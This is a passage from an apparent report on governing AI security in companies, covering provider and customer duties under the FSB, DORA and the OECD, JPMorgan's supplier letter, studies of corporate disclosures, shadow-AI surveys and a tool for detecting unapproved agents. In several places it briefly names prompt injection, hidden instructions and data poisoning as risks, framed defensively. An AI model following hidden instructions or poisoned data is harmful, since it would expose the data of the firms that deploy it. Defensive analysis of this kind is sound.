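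| Subject | Model, platform and application providers | AI customer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent assessment | Hire independent assessors for the parts they control, with simulated attacks where applicable | Read the reports, look for gaps that affect its own use and raise them |
| Assessment after major changes | Reassess after a new model, a security incident or a change in the law | Verify the providers' statements and compare the risk with its own tolerance |
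| Audit evidence | Keep model documents, security settings and test results | Request evidence on AI-specific controls and record its own settings |
| Repairs | Fix faults in order of risk and test again | Track critical repairs and confirm that they work for its own use |
| Security baseline | Set minimum requirements for their systems | Set the standard by which it will judge providers |

For the claims assistant, the model provider has to test how easily the model follows hidden instructions. The platform provider protects the service that receives the insurer's requests, including the access keys. One company may fill both roles. The insurer built the assistant, so it is the application provider and is responsible for the permission check on claim files. It is also the AI customer, because its own handlers use the assistant.

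Under the matrix, a customer should read the application provider's independent assessment critically, but here the insurer is both customer and provider, so it would be reviewing itself. As with testing before release, it needs outsiders to do the assessment, and their report should go to someone who did not build the assistant, such as the head of internal audit. A favorable report on the model provider is no substitute, because those assessors did not examine the insurer's permission check.

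After a model update, the provider has to reassess the new model and the insurer has to retest its own safeguards. Neither can rely entirely on the other's checks.

The customer guidelines largely tell the insurer to review, verify and request things. The insurer is supposed to obtain a provider's audit report, for example, but only the contract or the law can oblige the provider to hand it over.

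### Monitoring and exit

After signing, the insurer has to keep the evidence up to date. The banks in the FSB's case study schedule periodic reassessments and require suppliers to notify them of changes. The insurer could also rerun a fixed set of test invoices every month. If the answers changed sharply and the provider had not announced a change, the insurer would have reason to ask whether the notice clause was working.

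An exit plan explains how work would continue if the provider failed, withdrew the service or became too risky to use. The FSB suggests switching to another provider or doing the work manually. The insurer's handlers processed claims before it had an assistant, but returning to manual work may become harder each year as the company hires fewer handlers and those who remain get out of practice. DIGIT lists this loss of skills among the risks in the FSB's final report.

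Changing providers also involves more than replacing an access key. GFMA notes that the major providers often have their own safeguards, logs and control interfaces, which customers cannot carry over to a competitor. Our insurer would have to rewrite the assistant's instructions for the new model, rebuild its monitoring and repeat its security tests. A realistic exit plan would include trying a second model on past claims and using the results to estimate how long the full move would take.

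Two suppliers may also depend on the same third company. If the insurer's scanning program and its claims assistant both use one provider's model, an outage of that model would stop both, even though the procurement office sees two separate contracts. The FSB therefore recommends that firms record their exposure along the whole supply chain. It also suggests asking providers how they have tested their ability to cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy.

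### What regulators and the OECD expect

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, the report recommends 12 practices, one of them on managing outside AI providers, and the FSB added material on third-party risks after the consultation. The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and to the importance of the AI.

Voluntary guidance can still come to be treated as a requirement. The June draft asked firms to manage third-party risks "appropriately". Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's summary, turned this into an instruction to expand checks on vendors, contractual protections, monitoring and exit planning. GFMA asked the FSB to make clear that its practices and case studies were only illustrations, because it did not want supervisors to turn them into detailed requirements. A bank that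 ignored the list would risk having to justify that decision to its supervisor.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding on most financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers digital services in general, so an outside language model service normally falls under it, just as a cloud database does. A firm must assess a technology provider before signing a contract and keep a register of these contracts. The contracts must cover, among other things, where the provider processes data, whether it may subcontract, how it will help in an incident and when the customer may terminate.

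DORA is stricter when the service supports a "critical or important" function. The contract must then give the firm and its supervisors rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm needs an exit plan. Handling claims is central to an insurer's business, but our insurer might argue that an assistant doesn't support that function in any important way if it only drafts summaries. The insurer would have a reason to argue this, because it could then demand less from the provider. The argument weakens as handlers come to depend on the tool.

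European supervisors can also designate some technology providers as critical to the financial sector and oversee them directly, which lets them examine a provider's risks in ways few customers could on their own. GFMA points out that financial regulators' rules in other jurisdictions often do not apply directly to outside providers, though the UK has a similar regime for critical third parties.

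The OECD's guidance is broader, covering all industries and harm to people as well as losses to the company. It recommends screening suppliers before they can compete for a contract and keeping an up-to-date registry of AI systems. The risks it lists include poor working conditions for the people who label training data, which a security review would not cover.

The OECD's most distinctive advice is that buyers should examine their own purchasing practices, which may prevent suppliers from meeting the standards those buyers set. For example, if an insurer demands a working assistant in six weeks at the lowest price, a small supplier may skip the security testing and claim on the questionnaire to have done it. The OECD suggests giving smaller suppliers resources and training. That is sensible for a local software firm but is of little relevance to a provider much larger than its customer.

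### JPMorgan Chase's letter to suppliers

In April 2025, Opet, the chief information security officer of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). The letter is mainly about software as a service, meaning programs that run on the supplier's computers and are used over the internet, but commentators soon described it as a landmark for AI purchasing. Opet argued that companies now depend on a few suppliers, that competition pushes those suppliers to release features before securing them, and that the usual ways of connecting their products break down the barriers around a customer's internal systems. Incidents at suppliers had forced the bank to cut off some of them over the previous three years.

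Opet mentioned AI in two places. His example of a dangerous connection was an AI calendar service that reads a company's email using a stored token, a digital pass that replaces a password. An attacker who took over the service could read the email too. He later listed AI and AI agents among the fast-growing services that spread these risks. He did not ask suppliers for any document about AI.

Some summaries included claims that are not in the letter. Buckley (2025) wrote in *Infrastructure for Trust*, an article for the trade association techUK, that the bank now required suppliers to document training data, model development and fairness assessments, and that the letter supplied templates for different types of AI system. This Week Health's *JPMorgan Warns Suppliers AI Deployment Risks Surge Amid Security Lapses* attributed to the letter a finding that 78% of companies' AI systems lacked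 adequate security, and reported that the bank had committed $2 billion to AI security. Infosecurity Magazine's *JPMorgan CISO Urges SaaS Security Reset* accurately summarised the letter as a warning about software services.

The letter is therefore poor evidence that large banks demand AI documentation. Its argument still applies to AI, because an assistant is most useful when it can access a company's email and files. If our insurer connects an outside assistant to its claims archive, least privilege also applies to the access token, which should open only the necessary files and expire quickly.

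Opet also asked suppliers for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" instead of annual compliance checks. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), a log of that December's changes to the bank's separate, detailed supplier rules, shows how far the rules moved in this direction. The changes, none of which mentions AI, require suppliers to monitor continuously for cyber threats, run a penetration-testing programme and keep a list of the components in all their software.

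Other changes went the opposite way. Suppliers must assess how well their controls work once a year, the frequency that Opet had criticised. The bank also deleted phrases calling for validation that suppliers did not use data beyond the agreed terms and for evidence that they had followed its retention and destruction rules. The underlying duties remain, and individual contracts may still require proof. But with AI, unauthorised use of data is one of the failures that customers are least able to detect themselves, so the phrase about data use would have been worth keeping.

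### Promises and bargaining power

A provider's answers to a questionnaire can be wrong or out of date. Its staff may have misunderstood a question, described a plan as if it were already in place, or answered truthfully about a system that the company later changed. Buyers who send hundreds of questions also tend to receive prepared answers, which take staff time to read. On this view, much vetting protects the purchasing department from blame but does nothing to protect data.

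Questionnaires are still useful in two ways, though neither prevents a breach. The insurer can make the answers part of the contract, so that a false answer gives it a legal claim. It can also ask for things that are harder to invent, such as the date of the last attack test, the faults the testers found and proof of the repairs.

The insurer gets firmer protection from controls that do not depend on the provider's honesty. It can remove names and policy numbers before a letter leaves its systems, and leave out medical reports that the assistant does not need, so the provider cannot leak them. However, an unusual injury may identify a claimant without a name, and an assistant that sees less of the file will give poorer answers.

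Bargaining power is a harder problem. GFMA told the FSB that financial institutions may lack the power to negotiate protective terms with AI providers, may be unable to replace a system, and know far less about the risks than the providers do. GFMA has an interest in the outcome, since its members would have less to do if regulators expected less of them. But it represents some of the world's largest financial firms, and if they have trouble obtaining audit rights, a regional insurer or a mid-sized manufacturer will have more trouble.

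Buyers can partly make up for this by acting together. The FSB suggests pooled audits, in which several customers share one auditor, and model cards designed for the financial sector. GFMA also favours standard disclosures, and wants providers to announce material model changes promptly. Providers are more likely to agree to these measures because they take less work than answering every customer separately. The measures also give small customers the same information as large ones. However, a standard disclosure will not cover an individual buyer's files and permissions.

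Legal requirements help more where they exist. An insurer covered by DORA may not lawfully use a provider's service for a critical function without audit rights, and it can tell the provider so. A provider that wants European banks and insurers as customers then has a commercial reason to offer all of them an audit clause. Companies in most other industries have no equivalent argument.

Any company can refuse to buy, and Opet urged customers to reject unsafe connections until suppliers offered something better. But one refusal will have little effect on a dominant provider, and if other providers offer similar terms, the company may have to give up the tool. It may lose little by giving up a tool that rewrites public brochures, but if the tool is a claims assistant that its competitors already use, managers will be under pressure to accept the terms and rely on compensating controls.

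No purchasing department can solve a whole industry's dependence on a few providers. Each insurer might have a sound plan to switch to the same second provider, but that provider may not have the computing capacity to take them all at once. GFMA is right that this is a risk for the whole system, and the FSB's proposal for joint exercises with providers addresses it better than more paperwork at each firm. The FSB also reported in October 2025 that limited data and a lack of transparency made dependence on outside providers particularly difficult to monitor.

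## What large studies of company documents show

Since 2024, researchers have tried to estimate how many companies have rules on AI, which a clause-by-clause comparison of nine policies cannot show. They search the public documents of hundreds or thousands of companies, usually with a language model doing the first reading. The shares they report range from under 3% to more than two-thirds, mainly because they counted different things.

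### How the researchers chose their companies

*IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) is an early collection of 160 guidelines and policy statements on generative AI from companies in 14 industries, first released in June 2024. The collection is useful for studying wording, but it cannot show how common such policies are, because the researchers replaced any company without guidelines with a similar one that had them. The texts average about 650 words, which leaves little room for procedures. For an estimate of how many organisations had rules, the paper cites the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that 26% of organisations had a policy on generative AI and another 23% were writing one.

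Later researchers chose the companies first and then looked for documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies for the research group MIT FutureTech. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in early 2026, including an annual report from every company and whatever AI policies, principles and sustainability reports they could find.

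Jaworski and Sutton's *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used only annual reports but far more of them, with 9,821 published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 companies listed in the UK. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), the first report of their AI Company Data Initiative, has the broadest sample, with 2,972 companies worldwide. It draws on public documents from the project's pilot year, 2025. Companies could also correct or add to their entries, but the report thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices.

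Only the MIT sample supports an estimate for a wider group, because half of it was drawn at random. The UK researchers included nearly every listed company whose reports they could obtain. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO favoured large employers and industries where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, so their percentages don't represent companies in general.

### Risks to a company's own AI

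Saeri and colleagues checked whether companies acknowledged 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to the energy use of data centres. They counted a risk as acknowledged if the company publicly recognised that it existed or was relevant, even if the company described no response. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. For the 1,000 largest, the estimate is 62%, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

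The category closest to the subject of an AI security policy is "AI security vulnerabilities", meaning weaknesses that let someone break into or manipulate an AI system. Fifteen of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it, as did an estimated 2.4% of the 1,000 largest. That estimate is imprecise because each of the 100 randomly drawn companies stands for nine, and only one of them acknowledged the risk. The true share could be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.4%, which is low even at the upper end.

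More than twice as many of the 100 largest companies, 35%, acknowledged that people could use AI for cyberattacks or weapons. One likely reason is that a company can easily add AI-written phishing emails to the cyber risks already in its annual report, but must know something about its own AI systems to describe their weaknesses. The 15% also excludes leaks of personal and confidential data through AI, which a security policy covers. Saeri and colleagues counted these leaks under loss of privacy, which 26% acknowledged.

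Among the 100 largest companies, the share that acknowledged AI security vulnerabilities varied widely by role. It was 69% for developers of general-purpose models, 40% for suppliers of chips, cloud computing or data for AI, 25% for developers of specialised systems and 16% for deployers, which use AI in their work or products. A company can have several roles, and 96 of the 100 are deployers, so the deployer figure is almost the same as the overall one.

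Nine of the 13 developers of general-purpose models acknowledged the risk, compared with six of the other 87 companies, or 7%. Two of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies in the top 100 did. The 272 AI risk specialists whom the MIT group had surveyed earlier rated finance as extremely vulnerable to this risk.

The examples of acknowledgement given by Saeri and colleagues range from warnings to instructions. Meta warned investors that its AI work exposes it to prompt injection and to the theft of model weights. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, requires suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources as protection against data poisoning. This rule is more specific than any of the eight company policies compared earlier, none of which names data poisoning. GE Vernova put it in a document on third-party cyber security, so someone reading only AI policies would miss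 it.

UK companies mentioned an AI-related cybersecurity risk in 25.7% of the annual reports published in 2025, up from 0.9% in 2020. This is not comparable with the MIT figure of 15%, because Jaworski and Sutton count both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, such as phishing, fraud and deepfake phone calls.

Their third-party category is closer to the commitment to vet AI providers. It covers dependence on AI vendors and failures elsewhere in the supply chain, and its share rose from 0.3% to 12.2% over the same period. In 19.2% of the 2025 reports, companies named an AI vendor or described their AI as in-house or from an unnamed supplier. Microsoft was named most often. In 65 reports, the company indicated that it relied on an outside provider but did not identify it. Relying on a provider is a reason to vet it, but these disclosures do not show whether companies did so.

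### From a mention to a control

UK companies mentioned AI as a risk in 2.8% of reports in 2020 and 41.2% in 2025. The share tripled in 2024, the first full round of reports after ChatGPT's release. Jaworski and Sutton also rated how informative each passage was. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" is boilerplate, because almost any company could print it. A statement that AI regulation may affect compliance is moderate, because it identifies an area but no mechanism or response. A substantive passage includes both a mechanism and a response, such as a statement that the company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the AI Act by a stated date.

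Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had substantive risk disclosure. That is about a tenth of the reports that mentioned AI risk, and that share has barely changed since 2023. Companies are therefore writing about AI risk more often, but not in more detail.

The 4.3% is a strict measure, however, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A report that described one control in detail but mentioned AI risk vaguely in five other places was rated only moderate. The share of reports with at least one detailed passage is therefore at least 4.3% and probably higher. The rating also covers every kind of AI risk, so a detailed passage may have nothing to do with security.

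Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one measure against an AI risk. They had planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. Two people reading the same passage often disagreed about what kind of measure it described, partly because the categories were unfinished. Still, if trained readers cannot tell what a measure is, an outsider has little chance of checking whether it works.

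The 2,972-company study contains the most direct counts of the arrangements behind a policy:

| What the company reports publicly | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal registry of AI models | 2.7% |
| A taskforce on AI safety and security | 2.5% |

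The more practical an arrangement was, the fewer companies mentioned it. Only about 80 mentioned a model registry, which is close to what this report calls an AI register. Among companies with an AI strategy, 24% had a policy for evaluating training data (roughly 10% of the whole sample) and about one in five had a policy on sharing data with AI providers (roughly 9%). The training-data policies are mainly about quality and fairness, so even companies that have one may have no rule against tampering.

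Part of the gap between 40% and 2.7% probably comes from what companies choose to publish, so the gap in their actual practices is likely smaller. Investors ask about board oversight, which gives companies a reason to publicise it. Few outsiders ask whether a company keeps a list of its models, and publishing the list would help an attacker. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO add that companies can formalise and communicate board structures more readily than everyday processes.

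### How reliable the counts are

All three recent studies used language models to read the documents, with different amounts of human checking. Saeri and colleagues searched for 165 terms and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify the passages that contained them. A person then reviewed the evidence and decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders about whether a risk was present more closely than the coders generally agreed with one another. The coders' disagreements show that people sometimes differ on what counts as acknowledging a risk.

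Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 24,189 passages from the UK reports without a person reviewing each one. Jaworski and Sutton compared its labels with a human annotator's on 474 passages. The model found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and 82% of its risk labels were correct. That is accurate enough to trust the steep rise since 2020, but not to treat the 41.2% figure as precise to a tenth of a percentage point.

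The model did much worse at sorting risks into ten categories. For each passage, the researchers divided the number of labels that the model and the annotator shared by the number that either had used. The average score was 0.33, which is what a passage would get if the annotator chose only cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and reputation. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of the disagreement to extra labels from the model, which they often found valid on a second look. But only one person annotated the passages, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed.

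The cybersecurity and third-party shares are therefore rough, and may be too high. The model was also instructed to include weak hints. For example, a sentence about a board setting new governance standards for AI and cybersecurity risk counted as a faint mention of cybersecurity risk, even though it describes a response rather than a particular threat. The test passages came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so the model's accuracy on smaller companies is unknown.

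In the 2,972-company study, a language model filled in an entry only where a document contained explicit evidence, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The published report contains at least one error, giving the share of companies that follow a named AI governance framework as 13% in some places and 28.7% in another. The 13% figure fits the report's statement that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework.

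### Why the percentages differ

Several of the main results are close to 40%, but they don't confirm one another because they measure different things, as the table shows. The table includes two counts from earlier sections, one from S&P Global's questionnaire and one from EIOPA's survey of insurers.

| Source | Companies | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 100 largest worldwide, early 2026 | Any AI risk acknowledged in a public document | 68% |
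| Saeri and colleagues | 1,000 largest worldwide, early 2026 | The same | 38% (estimate) |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK listed companies, 2025 | AI mentioned as a risk in the annual report | 41.2% of reports |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | 2,972 worldwide, 2025 | A public AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| S&P Global | Companies that answered a voluntary question, 2024 | An AI policy, or AI rules in another policy, on at least one of four subjects | Just over a third |
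| EIOPA | European insurers, survey published in 2026 | A dedicated AI policy, public or not | 49% |

Only the last two rows count policies. An AI strategy may be a plan to sell more products with AI, guidelines may not be binding, and mentioning a risk is even less like having a policy. The MIT researchers excluded internal staff policies that companies had not meant to publish, so their 62% is not the share of large companies without AI rules. At least three of the 100 largest companies reported a control without acknowledging a risk, since 71 reported a control and only 68 acknowledged a risk.

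Company size has a large effect on these figures, so any claim about what "large companies" do depends heavily on the size cutoff. The MIT figures show this most clearly, because the same people used the same method for both groups and the share fell from 68% to 38%. In the UK, 68.6% of 2025 reports from companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest listed firms, mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Worldwide, 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion had a public AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion.

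The law also differs between countries. UK companies must describe their main risks in the annual report, and American listed companies have a similar duty, so researchers will find more risk statements in those countries than in countries without such a rule. In the 2,972-company sample, a quarter of companies in Europe and the UK let people ask for their data to be deleted and kept out of AI systems, compared with 16% overall. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO attribute most of that difference to the GDPR. Language may also affect the results, because the MIT team designed its automated search for English, though a Chinese speaker read seven Chinese documents by hand.

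Some of the differences arise because the studies cover different years. The share of UK company reports that mentioned AI risk was 9.8% in 2023 and more than four times that two years later, so S&P Global's 2024 count may already be well out of date. Of the first 339 UK reports of 2026, 66.4% mentioned AI risk, but companies that report early in the year may not be typical.

### Two readings of silence

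A company that publishes nothing about the security of its AI may have no rules or may keep its rules private. Researchers can't tell which from its public documents.

Companies have reasons to keep their rules private, since details can help attackers and, as Jaworski and Sutton suggest, specific statements may create legal liability. An EIOPA survey gives some support to the idea that companies have policies they don't publish. Almost half of the insurers surveyed had a dedicated AI policy, although very few insurers publish one. But insurers are more closely regulated than most companies, so this share can't be used to estimate how many companies in other industries have unpublished policies.

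Security is a much better reason for silence about controls than for silence about risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company can state that AI security vulnerabilities are relevant to it without describing its defences. Attackers learn nothing from hearing that a company worries about prompt injection, and Meta has named it without any obvious disadvantage. The legal argument for silence is also weaker for risks, because a company that warns investors about a risk is usually in a better position if the risk materialises.

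A company may also say nothing about AI risk because it barely uses AI, or because the risk is minor next to its other problems. This is plausible for a mining company, but less so for companies that describe using AI in the same report. Companies on AIM wrote about using AI in 30.4% of their 2025 reports but mentioned AI risk in only 6.4%. Among data infrastructure companies, 11 of 20 reports described using AI and only two mentioned it as a risk. Low use of AI cannot explain that gap, though 20 reports are too few for a firm conclusion.

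In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues emailed companies a page listing the documents they had found and invited corrections. Of the 173 companies that received the email, 16 replied. Most companies therefore had a chance to point out a missing document and didn't. This does little to settle whether any were missing, since the email may have gone to an investor-relations inbox where nobody felt responsible for it.

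If a company doesn't mention a particular control, such as a model registry, that is only weak evidence that it lacks one. But if a large company promotes its own use of AI and mentions no AI risks at all, its board has probably not given those risks much attention, even if its security staff have. It would still be unfair to call any single company unprotected because of what it left out of its annual report.

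### What documents can show about enforcement

A published clause shows only that a rule exists in writing, which is the first level of enforcement. For the second level, 40% of companies have board or committee oversight of AI and 31% have a governance team. These figures are useful evidence that somebody is responsible for AI, but not that anyone is responsible for a particular security clause or that staff have a procedure to follow.

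These studies rely on what companies say about their own security. A company's claim that it tests its models against attack may be true, but the researchers did not inspect any test results. A detailed report may reflect better lawyers and communications staff rather than better controls. The researchers did not check companies' reports against inspections of their systems, so it is not known whether companies that disclose more detail are better protected.

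Annual reports are an especially poor place to look for breaches. Jaworski and Sutton searched 9,821 of them for past incidents in which AI had caused harm. Their model flagged passages in only seven reports, and when they read those passages, they found real incidents in four. UK companies have surely had more than four AI incidents in six years. They report them elsewhere or not at all, so an annual report that mentions no incidents doesn't show that a company's rules are working.

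A change in the UK may produce better evidence about the third level, whether controls are running. For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, the UK Corporate Governance Code requires boards to declare whether their most important internal controls were effective, which gives them a reason to ask for proof. But each board decides which controls are important enough to include, and it may leave out those on AI. The code also does not apply to AIM companies, which disclose the least.

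Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which measure addresses which risk. Companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could start from the list the standard already requires, which includes every control and a reason for including or excluding it. If they published those lists, an outsider could at least see whether a company claims to restrict access to its training data.

Climate reporting suggests that disclosure can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that UK listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after a rule required them to publish those emissions. However, emissions are easier to compare than AI security because every company reports them in tonnes. AI security has no such unit, and a company could satisfy a disclosure rule by adding another moderate paragraph to its annual report.

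## Whether staff follow the rules: surveys and measured use of AI tools

Researchers study whether staff follow AI rules by surveying them or by examining records from company networks and computers. Employees may hide rule-breaking in a survey, and company records don't show what they do on private phones. Many published figures come from firms that sell monitoring software or workplace AI, which benefit if the problem looks large.

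### Where the 71% comes from

In September 2026, the NCSC warned that shadow AI was likely to persist because staff adopt new tools faster than employers can assess them. The agency cited research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

The figure comes from Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*, a press release about a survey of 2,003 UK employees that the polling company Censuswide conducted for Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft sells workplace AI, and its UK chief executive argued in the release that only "enterprise-grade AI" gives employees what they want securely. The NCSC repeated the figure, but that is not independent confirmation.

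The finding that 71% of employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work is good evidence that much AI use happens outside employers' control, but it does not measure how many employees break a rule. The release does not give the exact question, and "have used" would include someone who tried a chatbot once. Weekly use was 51%. Some unapproved tools may also not have been forbidden. Asked why they used these tools, 28% said their company provided no approved option, and some of those companies may have had no rule on AI use.

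### Senior leaders and other staff

Teramind's *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026) reports that 69% of top executives put speed before security when using AI tools, compared with 37% of frontline staff. Human Resources Director covered these figures in *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (June 2026). Teramind sells software that monitors employees, and in its methodology note it describes the findings as "directional" rather than statistically representative.

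The comparison is weaker than it looks because the source of the 37% figure for frontline staff is unclear. Teramind's press release *Your Approved AI Tools Are the New Governance Blind Spot* (2026) describes a survey of 300 security executives, whose answers cannot establish a percentage for frontline staff. The release also names IBM and Gartner as sources, but neither is obviously the source of the figure.

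The 69% figure had appeared months earlier. In January, SecurityBrief UK's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reported on a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by BlackFog, another security vendor. TechIntelPro described what appears to be the same survey, in which 69% of top executives and 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents put speed ahead of security. Teramind may have reused BlackFog's figure, so the two vendors' reports should not count as separate confirmation.

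An executive who believes speed should come first may still follow the rules. In a survey about behaviour by the news site Cybernews, 93% of executives and senior managers said they used unapproved AI tools, compared with 59% of all respondents, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. If leaders do break the rules more often, enforcement becomes harder, because a security team may hesitate to report the people who approve its budget.

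Two other surveys give lower figures. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026), an article for Thomson Reuters, cites a report in which 27% of government professionals used tools their organisation had not approved. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed 48,000 people worldwide for a 2025 study and found that 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026).

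| Survey | Sponsor's or publisher's business | Sample | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Workplace AI | 2,003 UK employees | Has used unapproved consumer AI at work | 71% |
| Teramind | Staff monitoring | 300 security executives; origin of the staff figure unclear | Puts speed before security when using AI | 69% of top executives, 37% of frontline staff |
| BlackFog | Security software | 2,000 UK and US employees at companies with over 500 staff | Puts speed before security | 69% of top executives |
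| Cybernews | Technology news | Over 1,000 US employees | Uses AI tools the company has not formally approved | 59%; 93% of executives and senior managers |
| Report cited by Butler | Information and AI tools for professionals | Government professionals | Uses AI tools the organisation has not sanctioned | 27% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | University and consultancy | 48,000 people worldwide | Has used AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% of employees |

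The Melbourne figure of 44% is the most useful here because it measures rule-breaking rather than the lack of approval, and its sample is by far the largest. A university also helped to run the survey, although its partner, KPMG, advises companies on AI. The true share could be higher, because 61% of employees in the same study said they had avoided revealing their use of AI. But the 44% covers every kind of policy breach, including some that put no data at risk, such as failing to label an AI-written document.

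Headlines can also misrepresent ordinary AI use as rule-breaking. Nasstar, an IT services company, puts the share of employees who use unapproved tools at 45% in the full title of *Shadow AI triples in a year*. The text attributes this figure to Verizon's 2026 breach report and describes it as the share who regularly use AI tools on work devices, which would include people using approved tools.

### Employees with and without rules

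None of these surveys shows whether having a rule makes a difference. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The University of Regensburg team, which has no monitoring product to sell, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work and compared the 103 whose employers had rules on it with the 121 who reported none.

The survey asked, "To what extent does your employer impose policies on the use of ChatGPT?" Respondents could tick several kinds of rule or choose "No restrictions". The most common rule, reported by 47 people, was to anonymise data before entering it. Only 12 said they had to complete training before using the tool.

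| Measure | Employer has rules (103) | No known rules (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on how ChatGPT handles data | 39% | 34% |
| Average number of different uses at work | 3.31 | 2.66 |
| Frequency of use (1 = less than weekly, 4 = daily) | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| Concern about privacy (1 = low, 5 = high) | 3.93 | 3.83 |

The knowledge test had 11 statements to mark true, false or "unsure", with "unsure" counted as wrong. The difference between the groups therefore amounts to about half a statement. It was statistically significant, but whether someone's employer had rules explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Even the better group did badly. Across both groups, 90% failed to recognise that OpenAI's privacy policy does not guarantee to anonymise personal information. An employee who believes it does may see little harm in pasting in a customer's letter.

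Employees subject to rules used ChatGPT for more kinds of work than employees without them, so the rules did not obviously deter use. Those with rules did not use it more often, despite the statement in the paper's conclusion that policies encourage frequent use.

The paper describes these differences as effects of the rules, which a single survey cannot establish. Nirschl and colleagues acknowledge that employers with rules may already have been more aware of privacy. Industry could also explain the differences, because a third of the respondents worked in technology, where employers may be more likely to have rules and staff may know more about software. The analysis did not adjust for this. Heavy use could also have led to the rules, since a company whose staff use ChatGPT for many tasks has more reason to write them.

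The researchers also relied on what employees knew to form the groups, so someone who had never read the company's policy went into the group without rules. People who read their employer's policies may also be more likely to read OpenAI's, and that alone could produce a difference of half a statement. A stronger study would test the same employees before and after their employer introduced rules, and compare them with staff at a similar company that had none.

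The answers are also old, probably from early 2024, when few companies had bought the business versions of ChatGPT. More importantly for a security team, the survey had no question about whether people obeyed the rules, so it cannot show whether the 47 who were supposed to anonymise their data did so.

### What network and device records show

Records of AI use, unlike surveys, do not depend on employees' honesty. DNSFilter, which sells software that monitors and blocks web traffic, sees the internet addresses that its customers' computers look up. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control*, reports that DNSFilter handled 3.4 billion requests to generative AI tools from more than 43,000 North American organisations in August 2026.

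DNSFilter compared this traffic with a survey of IT professionals. Only 0.5% of them thought that employees used more than ten AI tools, but 15.2% of the organisations connected to more than ten AI vendors over two working days. The company used these two figures to claim that the real rate is about 30 times the reported one. However, the typical organisation connected to five vendors, and 55.3% of the IT professionals had estimated three to five tools. Most of them may therefore have had a fair idea of the number, while a minority of organisations used far more.

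The survey and the traffic records may also cover different companies, and a vendor is not the same as a tool. An employee's computer can contact an AI vendor because a website has a built-in chatbot, even if the employee didn't choose to use it. Address records don't show what anyone typed or whether the employer had approved the tool. DNSFilter's customers blocked only 0.75% of AI requests, which could mean weak enforcement or a decision to allow AI.

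Records from computers are more detailed than surveys. Canale and Soulis cite Snyk, a security vendor that examined nearly 10,000 developers' machines and found at least one MCP server on about half of them. An MCP server is a connector that gives an AI model access to files or other software. Developers use far more of these tools than most employees do, so the figure is a poor guide to what other staff, such as an insurer's claims handlers, have installed.

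### Detecting unapproved agents

An AI agent on an employee's computer is harder to find than a chatbot in a browser. It may be a short script that an employee wrote, with no product name or installer. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that looks for such agents, and published its code and tests.

Once an hour, the program lists the software running on the computer and the outside services each piece of software is connected to. It compares those services with a 184-entry catalogue of AI services. It also checks whether any software connected to an AI model has started a command shell, which lets software run instructions on the computer. It also looks for installed AI tools, their settings and traces of past use. If it finds an unapproved tool, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

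A detector needs to check which outside service a program contacts, because an AI agent can behave exactly like ordinary software. Canale and Soulis wrote pairs of programs that did the same things, except that one contacted an AI model and the other an ordinary service such as a software library. A detector that uses only behaviour must flag both programs in a pair or neither.

The program was tested on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless tasks, and everything was repeated five times. The table counts a program as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs.

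| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless tasks flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

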